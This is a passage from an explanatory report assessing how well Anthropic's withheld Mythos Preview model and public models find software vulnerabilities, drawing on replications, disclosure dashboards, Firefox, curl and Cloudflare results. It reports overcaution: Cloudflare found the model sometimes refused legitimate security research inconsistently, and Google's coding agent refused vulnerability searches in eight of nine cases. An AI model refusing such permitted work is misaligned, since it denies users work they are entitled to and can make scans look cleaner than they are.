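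Fort had also chosen the function for the models to examine, which in a real search would be one of a great many. The models didn't have to build an exploit either. They described how one might work after Fort told them which of FreeBSD's defences were missing, but nobody ran any code. Fort acknowledged these limits and wrote that Mythos was almost certainly very capable, but complained that Anthropic had made finding such flaws sound more exclusive than it was.

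### How much the hints helped

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much difference it makes to point a model at the right function. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, tested five public models on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, eight times each, first with the whole file and then with only the relevant function.

Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts when given the whole file. When given only the flawed function, it identified two of the flaw's three components seven times and all three once. The FreeBSD results were similar. Given the whole file, Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven attempts, but always after reporting something else, and GPT-5.4 listed the right function first in two attempts. Given only the function, both models listed the right problem first every time.

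Semgrep concluded that none of the models found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". This is a bit harsh, since the name of a function doesn't reveal what is wrong with it. A scaffold can also supply this hint by splitting a file into pieces and having the model examine each one.

The company Vidoc Security tested GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. Each model received a file and planned how to divide it, and a separate agent then examined each piece. The FreeBSD file had 42 pieces, with the flaw in the thirtieth, and both models found it in all three attempts. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 never found it. In Semgrep's tests, which used whole files, Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time. Dividing the file probably helped Opus 4.6, though the two companies' prompts and tools also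 differed.

Vidoc tried three other flaws from Anthropic's announcement. Both models found the one in Botan, a cryptography library, every time. Botan would accept a forged certificate if its name and key identifier matched those of a trusted one, and finding this flaw takes quite different reasoning from spotting a buffer overflow. Neither model fully identified the flaw in FFmpeg or the one in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. Scanning a file cost less than $30. Vidoc did not attempt any exploits or report how many false positives came from the other 41 pieces of the FreeBSD file.

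AISLE and Vidoc both sell systems built around AI models, which compete with what Anthropic was offering, and both concluded that the system matters more than the model. But they published failures as well as successes, which makes their results easier to trust. According to the penetration tester's essay, Bruce Schneier, who cited AISLE's test when calling Mythos marketing hype, is apparently an adviser to AISLE.

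### Searching without knowing where the flaw is

AISLE's second test addressed some of the objections to the first. Fort's *System Over Model* introduced the company's nano-analyzer, a simple scanner of about 1,700 lines of Python. For each file, a cheap model writes a briefing on what the code does, looks for bugs, and then reviews its own findings several times, searching the rest of the project for relevant text. The scanner never runs the code it examines.

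Fort used it in two experiments. In the first, Fort gave it the 1,653-line file containing the known FreeBSD flaw, before and after the patch, and ran each version three times per model.

| Model | Found the flaw | Didn't report it after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
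| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In Fort's first test, GPT-OSS-20b wrongly reported the patched function as vulnerable every time. In this test it did not, presumably because of the extra rounds of review, but it missed the real flaw once. The last column covers only reports of this flaw, so a model could score three out of three while falsely reporting flaws elsewhere in the file.

In the second experiment, Fort ran the scanner with GPT-5.4-nano on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The scan covered about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, and Fort examined the top 30 or 40 with the help of AI coding assistants. Several were real, previously unreported bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team was investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. These discoveries are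 better evidence than rediscovering the known flaw, because nobody could have steered the scanner towards them.

The model fees for both experiments, plus a scan of OpenBSD and some other tests, came to less than $100. Fort contrasted the model's low price with the tens of thousands of dollars Anthropic had quoted, but Anthropic's figure covered a much deeper search of other projects. The $100 also excludes the time people spent checking results. Fort didn't say how many of the top 30 or 40 findings were false, or report that the OpenBSD scan had found the 27-year-old flaw. The scanner would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE found with its full system.

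### A rerun on local models

In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher who writes as clearbluejar tried the same scanner with two open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card. The researcher scanned the part of FreeBSD that contained the known flaw, about 50 files and 20,000 lines.

Both models seemed to miss the flaw in the first run. Gemma 4 31B examined the right function but reported a length check that wasn't in the code. GPT-OSS-20b described the flaw correctly in one of three rounds of review but gave uncertain verdicts in the other two, so the scanner dropped the finding. When clearbluejar repeated the relevant steps, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 scans, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 reviews. The first run alone would have suggested that the models weren't good enough to find the flaw.

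The false positives were harder to get rid of. Gemma's scan produced 157 suspected flaws, and the scanner marked 30 of them as valid. After reading all 30, clearbluejar found one real bug, unrelated to the flaw Anthropic had described.

An extra stage, in which the same model checked whether an attacker could actually reach each suspected flaw, cut the list from 30 to five. The five still needed checking by hand. The new stage also kept the known flaw in five tests out of five, though clearbluejar had to supply that finding separately because the original scan had missed it. The whole project cost about $12. (The author sells a training course on building such systems.)

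### Two tests on more of Mythos Preview's discoveries

Tests on two or three famous flaws can't show much about the rest. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested models on six flaws that Mythos Preview had found or probably found. Each model was told which file contained the flaw, but given no other clue, and had three attempts at each flaw.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, finding the FreeBSD flaw three times and one of the FFmpeg flaws twice. A model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, but the identifier in the paper belongs to Claude Opus 4, which was about a year old. Kimi K2 never succeeded. No model found the OpenBSD flaw or the FFmpeg slice-numbering flaw. The models usually reported something, but most of their 53 candidates were plausible problems elsewhere in the file.

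Three attempts are too few to establish that a model can't find a flaw. A model with a one in five chance of success per attempt will fail all three about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%). Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs. David and Gervais acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of Mythos Preview's ability from the effect of the size of the search.

In *Will It Mythos?*, the developer swelljoe (2026) tested public models on nine flaws from Anthropic's disclosure list. swelljoe told the models which file to examine, let them read the rest of the project, and usually gave them one run per flaw. GPT-5.5, MiMo and Gemma 4 MoE each found four of the nine, though Gemma had some extra attempts because the software running it kept crashing. GPT-5.5 Pro used up its $100 budget on the first four flaws and found two of them.

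The developer, swelljoe, suspected that Anthropic was withholding Mythos because of its running costs, but was surprised by how hard the flaws were. A score of four out of nine from a single run is compatible with a true success rate of about 14% to 79%. The score may also be too high, because swelljoe left out any flaw that Opus 4.7 could not understand when pointed to it. Google's own coding agent refused to look for vulnerabilities in eight of the nine cases, so swelljoe had to pay for direct access to Google's models.

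The table compares these tests with Anthropic's original search.

| Test | Hints given | Code searched | False positives counted? | Exploit required? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, original search | None | Whole projects | Crash checks, but no overall rate | Requested for FreeBSD | Under $20,000 for OpenBSD, about $10,000 for FFmpeg |
| Fort, first test | Function and context; wraparound for OpenBSD | One function | Only on the patched FreeBSD function | No | Not stated |
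| Semgrep, April | File, then function | One file or function | No | No | Not stated |
| Vidoc Security | File | One file, in pieces | No | No | Under $30 per file |
| Fort, known flaw | File | 1,653 lines | Only for the known flaw | No | Part of the $100 below |
| Fort, FreeBSD kernel | None | About 35,000 files | No | No | Under $100, with other tests |
| clearbluejar | Part of the kernel | About 50 files | Yes | No | About $12 |
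| David and Gervais | File | One or two files | Wrong answers recorded, but no harmless code tested | No | About $152 |
| swelljoe | File | One file, with access to the rest | Yes | No | $100 for GPT-5.5 Pro; total not stated |

### A scanner that is right 90% of the time

Suppose a scanner recognises 90% of real flaws and wrongly flags 5% of harmless functions. A company runs it on a codebase of 10,000 functions, ten of which are flawed. The scanner finds nine of the flaws, but it also flags about 500 harmless functions. Fewer than 2% of its roughly 509 reports identify real flaws. If each report takes half an hour to check, one person would need more than six working weeks to check them all.

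A tester who gave the same scanner only the ten flawed functions would see it get nine right and might call it excellent. The 90% figure would be accurate, but the company couldn't tell from it whether the scanner was worth using.

Suppose a second stage reviews the reports, keeping 90% of the real ones and rejecting 95% of the false ones. That leaves about eight real flaws and 25 false positives, which a person could check in two days. In practice the second stage might do worse, because a model reviewing its own reports can repeat its mistakes. Running the software is a better check where possible. Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false positive among the FFmpeg findings, because a separate tool confirmed each memory error when it happened.

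De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, showed that a weak model can help find vulnerabilities when it has this kind of help. Their model, which has about 4 billion parameters, gives each function a score. Flawed functions scored higher than patched ones only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. So they used the model only to rank suspicious code that simple programs had picked out, and stronger AI agents and people checked the functions near the top.

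They searched more than 4,000 projects on three desktop machines and confirmed 187 memory errors. But in a separate test on 75 known vulnerabilities, the system ranked the flawed function among a project's top 25 candidates only 21% of the time, about 1.4 times as often as a random ordering would have.

### Tests with later public models

By August 2026, stronger public models were available, and customers could use a Mythos model through Anthropic's Claude Security product. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) compared these models on 144 real access-control flaws in four codebases. Such a flaw typically lets a user see someone else's records by changing an ID number in a request. The table shows some of the results.

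| Model | Reports that were correct | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| GLM 5.2 (open weights) | 82.6% | 16.0% |
| Mythos, in Claude Security | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open weights) | 88.9% | 6.7% |

Mythos found only 20 of the flaws, fewer than most of the public models. But Claude Security was looking for many kinds of vulnerability at once, and Semgrep used an AI judge to grade Claude Security's findings but fixed matching rules to grade the others. The scaffold also made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in one scaffold as in another, a bigger gap than the one between the best and worst models in the table. The results weaken the assumption that Mythos would be best at everything, but they don't show that the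 model itself was worse than its rivals at finding these flaws.

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about Mythos Preview in *SoK*, a broader review of published evidence on AI systems that find vulnerabilities in real software. They dated when each type of system first matched an expert's reliability without human help. The first did so in August 2025, months before Mythos Preview. Systems that anyone can sign up for followed about nine months later, though this figure is uncertain because leaving out the earliest source for either date could reduce it to almost nothing. Open-weight models followed in October 2026, about 14 months after the first. In the October result, 94.5% of the reports from a scaffold running DeepSeek V4 Pro were correct.

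By November 2026, only Mythos Preview, a restricted system, had shown this reliability on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years, such as OpenBSD and FFmpeg. However, Lbath and colleagues judge reliability by the share of a system's reports that are correct. DeepSeek V4 Flash's results in Semgrep's test show that a model can score well on this measure while missing almost every vulnerability.

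### What a replication can show about a withheld model

When a public model finds a flaw that a withheld model found first, it shows that detecting the flaw didn't require the withheld model. This was useful to know in April 2026 because companies that couldn't join Project Glasswing might otherwise have waited for access instead of scanning their code with the models they already had.

A replication is limited evidence that the public model would have found the flaw first, because the tester knows that a flaw exists, usually knows which file it is in, and can tell when the model's answer is correct. The tester can also keep adjusting the prompt until the model succeeds, which isn't possible when nobody knows the answer.

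The flaws available for testing may also be unusually easy. Anthropic said that the exploits it could discuss at launch were the simplest. Suppose a withheld model finds 100 flaws and its developer can publish only the ten easiest. A public model might find eight of those ten but only 20 of the other 90. Outsiders would see a success rate of 80%, but the rate across all 100 flaws would be 28%.

These flaws also become less useful as tests over time. Models trained after April 2026 may have Anthropic's explanation of the OpenBSD flaw in their training data, so they could recognise the code from memory. The unreported bugs that AISLE found in FreeBSD and the 187 memory errors that De Wachter and colleagues found are stronger evidence that public models can do useful work, because new discoveries avoid this problem. These findings still don't show that public models would find everything Mythos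 Preview did.

A fairer comparison would run both models in the same scaffold, with the same budget, on code with undiscovered flaws, and check every report from each. Only someone with access to the withheld model could do this. Cloudflare had that access and had already tried earlier models on its own code. It called Mythos Preview "a real step forward" but thought the model was different enough to make a clean comparison difficult.

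Epoch AI and the other outside evaluators found Mythos Preview's clearest lead in producing working exploits, which none of the replications required. Public models could also recognise flaws like the one in FreeBSD, so anyone who believed in April that only a withheld model could do so was overestimating how exclusive that ability was. It was a larger mistake to conclude from AISLE's eight successes that a model costing $0.11 per million tokens could replace Mythos Preview.

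## What did Mythos Preview find in real software?

The replications covered only a few flaws that Anthropic had chosen to describe, but Mythos Preview flagged thousands more. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic published totals from its scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Results for individual projects ranged from 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser to one in the file-transfer tool curl.

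### Anthropic's open-source scans

The largest figure Anthropic reported was 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, but people had checked only a small share of them. The table tracks those the model rated as serious.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos Preview, any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Judged real | 1,587 |
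| Judged real and high or critical | 1,094 |

Six outside security firms assessed most of the 1,752 findings, and Anthropic assessed a small share. They rejected 165 as false positives. Another 493 were real but less serious than the model had estimated. The model therefore overstated the severity of real flaws about three times as often as it reported flaws that didn't exist.

Anthropic then projected how many serious vulnerabilities the scans had already found:

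1,094 ÷ 1,752 ≈ 62.4%

6,202 × 62.4% ≈ 3,870

Anthropic's estimate of "nearly 3,900" serious findings assumes that the 4,450 unassessed findings would hold up as well as the 1,752 that people had assessed. That would be reasonable if Anthropic had picked the 1,752 at random, but it didn't say that it had. If reviewers started with the most convincing reports, a smaller share of the remaining findings would be serious. If that share were half as large as among the assessed ones, the total would be about 2,480.

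The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low, some of which are probably serious.

### Few patches by May

Anthropic also estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. These figures don't continue the table above, because the 530 include reports that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Anthropic sent 1,129 reports this way and counted 175 of them as high or critical severity, generally relying on the model's own rating.

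More of the 530 may have been worth fixing than the 75 known to be patched. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, many reports were recent, and Anthropic could miss patches that maintainers released without an announcement. Some maintainers had so many reports to deal with that they asked Anthropic to slow down.

One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A fake bank site could then have looked genuine to software that relied on wolfSSL.

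### The totals in November

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a disclosure dashboard. The table compares the dashboard's figures for 2 November with those for May, which The Decoder reported. Both columns cover flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
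| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November column includes findings from other Claude models, so it no longer covers Mythos Preview alone. Reviewers still had not looked at five-sixths of the 37,966 "candidates", or suspected flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produces as a candidate before anyone checks it, so the total is not a count of vulnerabilities.

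The 94% includes real bugs that someone had already reported, and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slower one. By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, up from one in sixteen in May. The rate may have risen partly because Anthropic had recently removed many duplicates from the number reported.

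On the dashboard, the firms agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating for 88% of 1,868 findings. Of the findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms put 96% in one of those two categories, compared with 69% of the real findings in May. These figures don't establish that the model had stopped overrating flaws, because the dashboard covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to serious ones. A flaw that a firm downgraded may therefore have been less likely to be counted. Of the 438 findings that Claude had rated medium or low, the firms raised 38 to high or critical, so the model sometimes underrated flaws too.

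### Firefox

Mozilla had much more complete results for Firefox. In April, it announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's own engineers had accepted and fixed these bugs, so the count is much more reliable than Anthropic's 23,019.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rated 180 of the flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In Mozilla's scheme, ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page can trigger a high-severity flaw. A moderate one requires the victim to do something unusual and complicated, and a low one does little harm.

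Mozilla can give a flaw a high rating without having a working exploit, and it usually doesn't try to build one. If a test case causes a certain kind of memory error, Mozilla assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it and starts working on a fix. In most cases a single flaw would not be enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker would need a second one to escape the browser's sandbox.

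In some searches, Mozilla asked the model to look only for ways to escape the sandbox. It let the model rewrite the code that runs inside the sandbox, as though an attacker had already taken control there. This is a sensible way to test the sandbox, but the flaws found this way are dangerous only in combination with others.

Mozilla published a dozen of the bug reports early so that outsiders could judge the quality of its AI-assisted work. One bug involved a web table with more than 65,535 rows. If a cell spanned all of them, the number of rows no longer fit in the 16 bits Firefox had reserved for it. Fuzzers had missed this for years. Another bug, in code that converts documents into web pages, was 20 years old. But Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen.

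Mozilla was also encouraged by some of the models' failures. It found in its logs that the models had tried many times to escape the sandbox with a trick that human researchers had used before. Every attempt failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

### Was Mythos Preview ten times better than Opus 4.6?

Two months before Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 found. Anthropic later pointed out that Mythos Preview had found more than ten times as many. Many of the extra flaws were serious. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* rated 14 of the 22, or 64%, as high-severity, and the share for Mythos Preview was 66%.

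But the searches were very different. Anthropic ran the first one itself over two weeks, starting with Firefox's JavaScript engine before moving on to other parts. Anthropic says it scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. The reports covered the 22 vulnerabilities and 90 other bugs.

Mozilla then built its own scaffold on top of the system it already used for fuzzing. It ran many searches in parallel, each aimed at one file, and told the model that the code contained a bug, which it should find and prove with a test. Mozilla's engineers improved these instructions over some time, initially with Opus 4.6, which found what they called an impressive number of new vulnerabilities. The system was already working well when they started using Mythos Preview in it.

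So the tenfold difference reflects a better model, a better scaffold and probably a larger search, though Mozilla didn't say how much computing either search used. But Opus 4.6 had searched first and found some of the easier bugs, which should have made the job harder for Mythos Preview. Mozilla's engineers thought newer models improved every part of the process, from finding a bug to explaining it.

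In April, a reader of LWN, a news site for Linux developers, objected that a proper experiment would have run Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on the same code under the same conditions. In a reply titled *another positive from the blog*, malmedal (2026) said that Mozilla was trying to improve its software rather than write an academic paper, and that its results were still useful to people deciding whether to use Mythos. Both points seem right. The results are good evidence that Mythos Preview was worth using on Firefox, but they don't reliably show how much better it was than Opus 4.6.

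Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271 from Mythos Preview, outsiders had reported 41 and Mozilla had found 111 internally. Roughly a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview but went into other releases, a third came from other AI models, and a third from techniques such as fuzzing. Other models were therefore also finding new bugs, though far fewer. Nobody knows how many they would have found with as much computing time as Mythos Preview had.

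Mythos Preview didn't find every vulnerability in Firefox. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed ones (EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026)). Some may have been in code that Mozilla added after April.

### curl

curl transfers data over the internet and runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation and signed a contract, but the access never arrived. Eventually someone who already had the model scanned curl and sent Stenberg a report.

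The Mythos Preview report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) classed one of the remaining four as an ordinary bug and the other three as false positives because they described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions. Epoch AI counted all four as false positives. The report also described about twenty bugs not labeled as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg thought nearly all of these were real.

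Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and that the model might be a little better than earlier tools, but not enough to make much difference. Stenberg also said that this was only one project and that Mythos might do much better on others.

In the previous eight to ten months, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, including fixes for perhaps a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledged that comparing those totals with Mythos Preview's is unfair to whichever tool goes last. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and two scanners each find 80% of the flaws present. The first finds 80. If the developers fix those, the second finds only 16 of the remaining 20.

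Epoch AI suggested that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. That may be true of this scan, but curl still had many vulnerabilities. Later in May, with half of the release cycle left, the project had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication (Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*). Researchers using AI were sending more than one security report a day. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Unless most of them were very new, the Mythos scan had missed many flaws that other people later found with other tools.

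A second scan that month came from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for open-source projects. Anthropic apparently doesn't say which model the service uses, so this result can't be credited to Mythos Preview or held against it. The scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the curl team reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
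| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The proposed fix for the last one would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to remove. The scanner had found a real problem 91% of the time, but a real vulnerability only 11% of the time. The 11% would have been somewhat higher a year earlier, before curl became stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg thought the reports were good but that the scanner classified problems as vulnerabilities far too readily, and he wondered whether curl should stay in the programme if later scans were similar.

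### Why Firefox and curl gave such different results

| | Firefox 150 | curl in May |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the search | Mozilla's security team | Someone outside the curl team |
| Size of the search | Many parallel searches | One initial scan |
| How the model checked its findings | Running test cases | Rereading the source code |
| Earlier AI-assisted work | 112 reports from Anthropic, plus Mozilla's own searches | 200–300 fixes |
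| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 271 | 1 |

Firefox is much larger than curl, and size alone could account for most of the gap in the number of flaws found. The curl scan covered 178,000 lines of code, while a modern browser has many millions. If Firefox were 50 times the size of curl and both had the same density of flaws that the model could find, 271 flaws in Firefox would correspond to about five in curl.

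Earlier scanning could account for some of the rest. curl is small enough for a few AI tools to examine thoroughly, and they had been doing so for most of a year. Firefox had also been through decades of fuzzing and expert review, but AI models had only recently become good enough to search it at scale.

The two searches also differed in method and effort. Mozilla's scaffold could test a suspected flaw by running Firefox and checking whether it crashed. According to the notes on the curl scan, models read files in parallel and then checked each suspected flaw against the source code. This approach might miss flaws that appear only when the program runs. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, whereas the curl result came from one person's first attempt. Running Mozilla's kind of search on curl would be a fairer test of the model.

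Mozilla and curl also judge severity by different standards. Mozilla assumes that many memory errors could be exploited, because a browser runs code from any website its user visits, and rates them as high-severity. The curl team considers how likely a flaw is to cause trouble in practice and often decides that it is just a bug. The Mythos scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl, so the different standards probably explain little of the gap in May, but they matter when comparing the projects' severity ratings.

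### Cloudflare and other partners

Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects and speeds up websites, was one of the more enthusiastic partners. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 rated high or critical. Cloudflare's team thought the model's false positive rate was better than that of human testers, but no rate was published for either.

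Cloudflare's own account, published four days earlier, gave no totals and focused more on how the model worked. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare*, reported that Cloudflare had tested the model on more than 50 code repositories and found that it could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. For example, one flaw might reveal where a program keeps its data in memory, and another might let an attacker change a few bytes at a known location. Each might get a low rating on its own, but together they could give the attacker control, a danger that adding up the individual ratings would miss.

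Other leading models found many of the same underlying bugs but were worse at turning them into attacks, according to Random Chaos' *Cloudflare puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview to work hunting bugs*. This agrees with the benchmark results. It also means Cloudflare could probably have found some of the 2,000 bugs with models it could already use.

Cloudflare also complained that the model sometimes refused legitimate security research and might accept a task in one run but refuse an equivalent one in the next, according to a summary of its post on the blog AppSec Adventures. A refusal can make a scan look better than it was. If the model refuses to examine five files out of a hundred and the scaffold doesn't detect this, those five will appear to have no flaws. Cloudflare had trouble separating useful findings from noise as well, even though it liked the model's false positive rate.

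Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was more restrained. According to Epoch AI, AWS thought Mythos Preview was better than earlier models and said it had helped "identify additional opportunities" to strengthen some of AWS's best-tested code. That phrase could mean anything from a serious vulnerability to a minor improvement.

### What a count of flaws leaves out

Suppose a company's new scanner reports 500 vulnerabilities. Engineers check them all and find that 400 are real and 60 of those are serious. They run their old scanner on the same code, with the same scaffold and budget, and it finds 45 of the 60. The new scanner has found 15 serious vulnerabilities that the old one missed, or 3% of the number it first reported. If the old scanner is also much cheaper, running it several more times might find some of those 15.

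None of the results from Anthropic, Mozilla, curl or Cloudflare includes enough information to calculate how much a company would lose by not having Mythos Preview. Mozilla comes closest, since it published severity ratings and fixed every flaw it counted. But it had no comparable run with an older model, and without that comparison, even a large number of real and serious flaws isn't enough to measure the loss.

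Counting CVE entries doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes Opus 4.6 look far better than Mythos Preview. When Mozilla released Firefox 150, it grouped the bugs it had found internally under three CVE entries, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Mozilla's announcement had attributed all but 45 of these 316 bugs to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had earlier reported 22 vulnerabilities found by Opus 4.6, and Mozilla had issued 22 CVEs for them.

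Mozilla has since started publishing a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally, so a similar batch today could add hundreds of entries to the catalogue. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warned in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because companies don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves. Some browser makers assign none, which can make their products look safer than Firefox.

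## What did firms gain from early access?

CVE counts are one of the few ways to compare firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that didn't, though they are a poor way to compare two scanners. Epoch AI counted the vulnerabilities rated high or critical that 21 large organisations published each month. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. It kept rising, to about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, according to an update (Epoch AI, 2026). The highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement was about 490.

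The 21 organisations included Adobe, Oracle and Intel, which Anthropic had not named as partners in April, though they may have been among the more than 40 other organisations it gave access to without naming. Serious vulnerabilities also rose elsewhere. In Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), the monthly total across all organisations that issue CVEs was 57% above the 2025 average in April and 99% above it in May.

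Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* objects to combining the totals of a chosen set of issuers, since a few can produce most of the rise. When the company examined the 100 most prolific issuers individually, only 24 had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months. The rise was broader by October, when Lbath and colleagues found it at about two thirds of the largest issuers, though six issuers accounted for two thirds of the increase.

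### A bigger budget also finds more flaws

Epoch AI pointed out that the spike could come from spending, which Glasswing's free credits and OpenAI's Daybreak both increased.

Suppose a company normally spends $100,000 searching its code with an older model and finds 20 serious flaws. It then gets $300,000 in credits for a new model and finds 60. If the older model would have found 45 with the same $300,000, the bigger budget accounts for 25 of the 40 extra flaws and the better model for 15.

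The published counts don't separate the two effects. That might not matter to a company deciding whether to join Glasswing, because the credits came with the access.

### Comparing partners with firms that could not join

A rise after launch also doesn't show what would have happened without the model. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London tried to estimate this by comparing partners with Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none could join.

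The method is called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose a partner published 30 vulnerabilities a month before the launch and 90 a month after, while an excluded firm went from 10 to 15. The excluded firm grew by half. If the partner had grown at the same rate without the model, it would have reached 45. It reached 90, so the estimated effect of access is to double the partner's output. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which nobody can observe directly.

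Mosk collected 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. The main comparison is between 13 partners and 267 Chinese firms, over the six months before and the six months after the launch. The partners are the twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The Chinese firms range from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers.

The partners' disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms', an increase of about 36 vulnerabilities per firm each month on top of the usual 29. High-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times, and those that an attacker could exploit remotely without an account about doubled, so the additional flaws were not mostly trivial. Other kinds of flaw rose at least as much as memory errors, which are easy for a model to confirm.

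These estimates weight small and large partners equally, so they don't show how unevenly the flaws were spread. The table shows the average number of vulnerabilities some of the firms published per month.

| Firm | Status in April | January 2024 – March 2026 | April–May 2026 | June–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Partner | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | Partner | 100 | 178 | 592 |
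| Apple | Partner | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | Partner | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Not a named partner | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Adobe | Not a named partner | 64 | 53 | 144 |
| Huawei | Excluded | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| TOTOLINK | Excluded | 23 | 72 | 41 |

JPMorganChase published no vulnerabilities before or after the launch, so a count of disclosures can't show what the bank gained.

Mosk tested whether the rise came from partners releasing old flaws they had held back, using the time between a firm reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry. The partners' median fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change relative to the Chinese firms. The most direct sign that access helped the people who had it is the increase in flaws found by the partners' own security teams, from an average of about 4 published a month to 32.

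### Did partners fix flaws as quickly?

Mosk found no sign that partners took longer to fix flaws after getting early access, relative to other vendors, though a security team that suddenly has twice as many flaws to fix might take longer over each one. The data make a slowdown of more than about 13% unlikely. They come from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and records when the vendor ships a fix.

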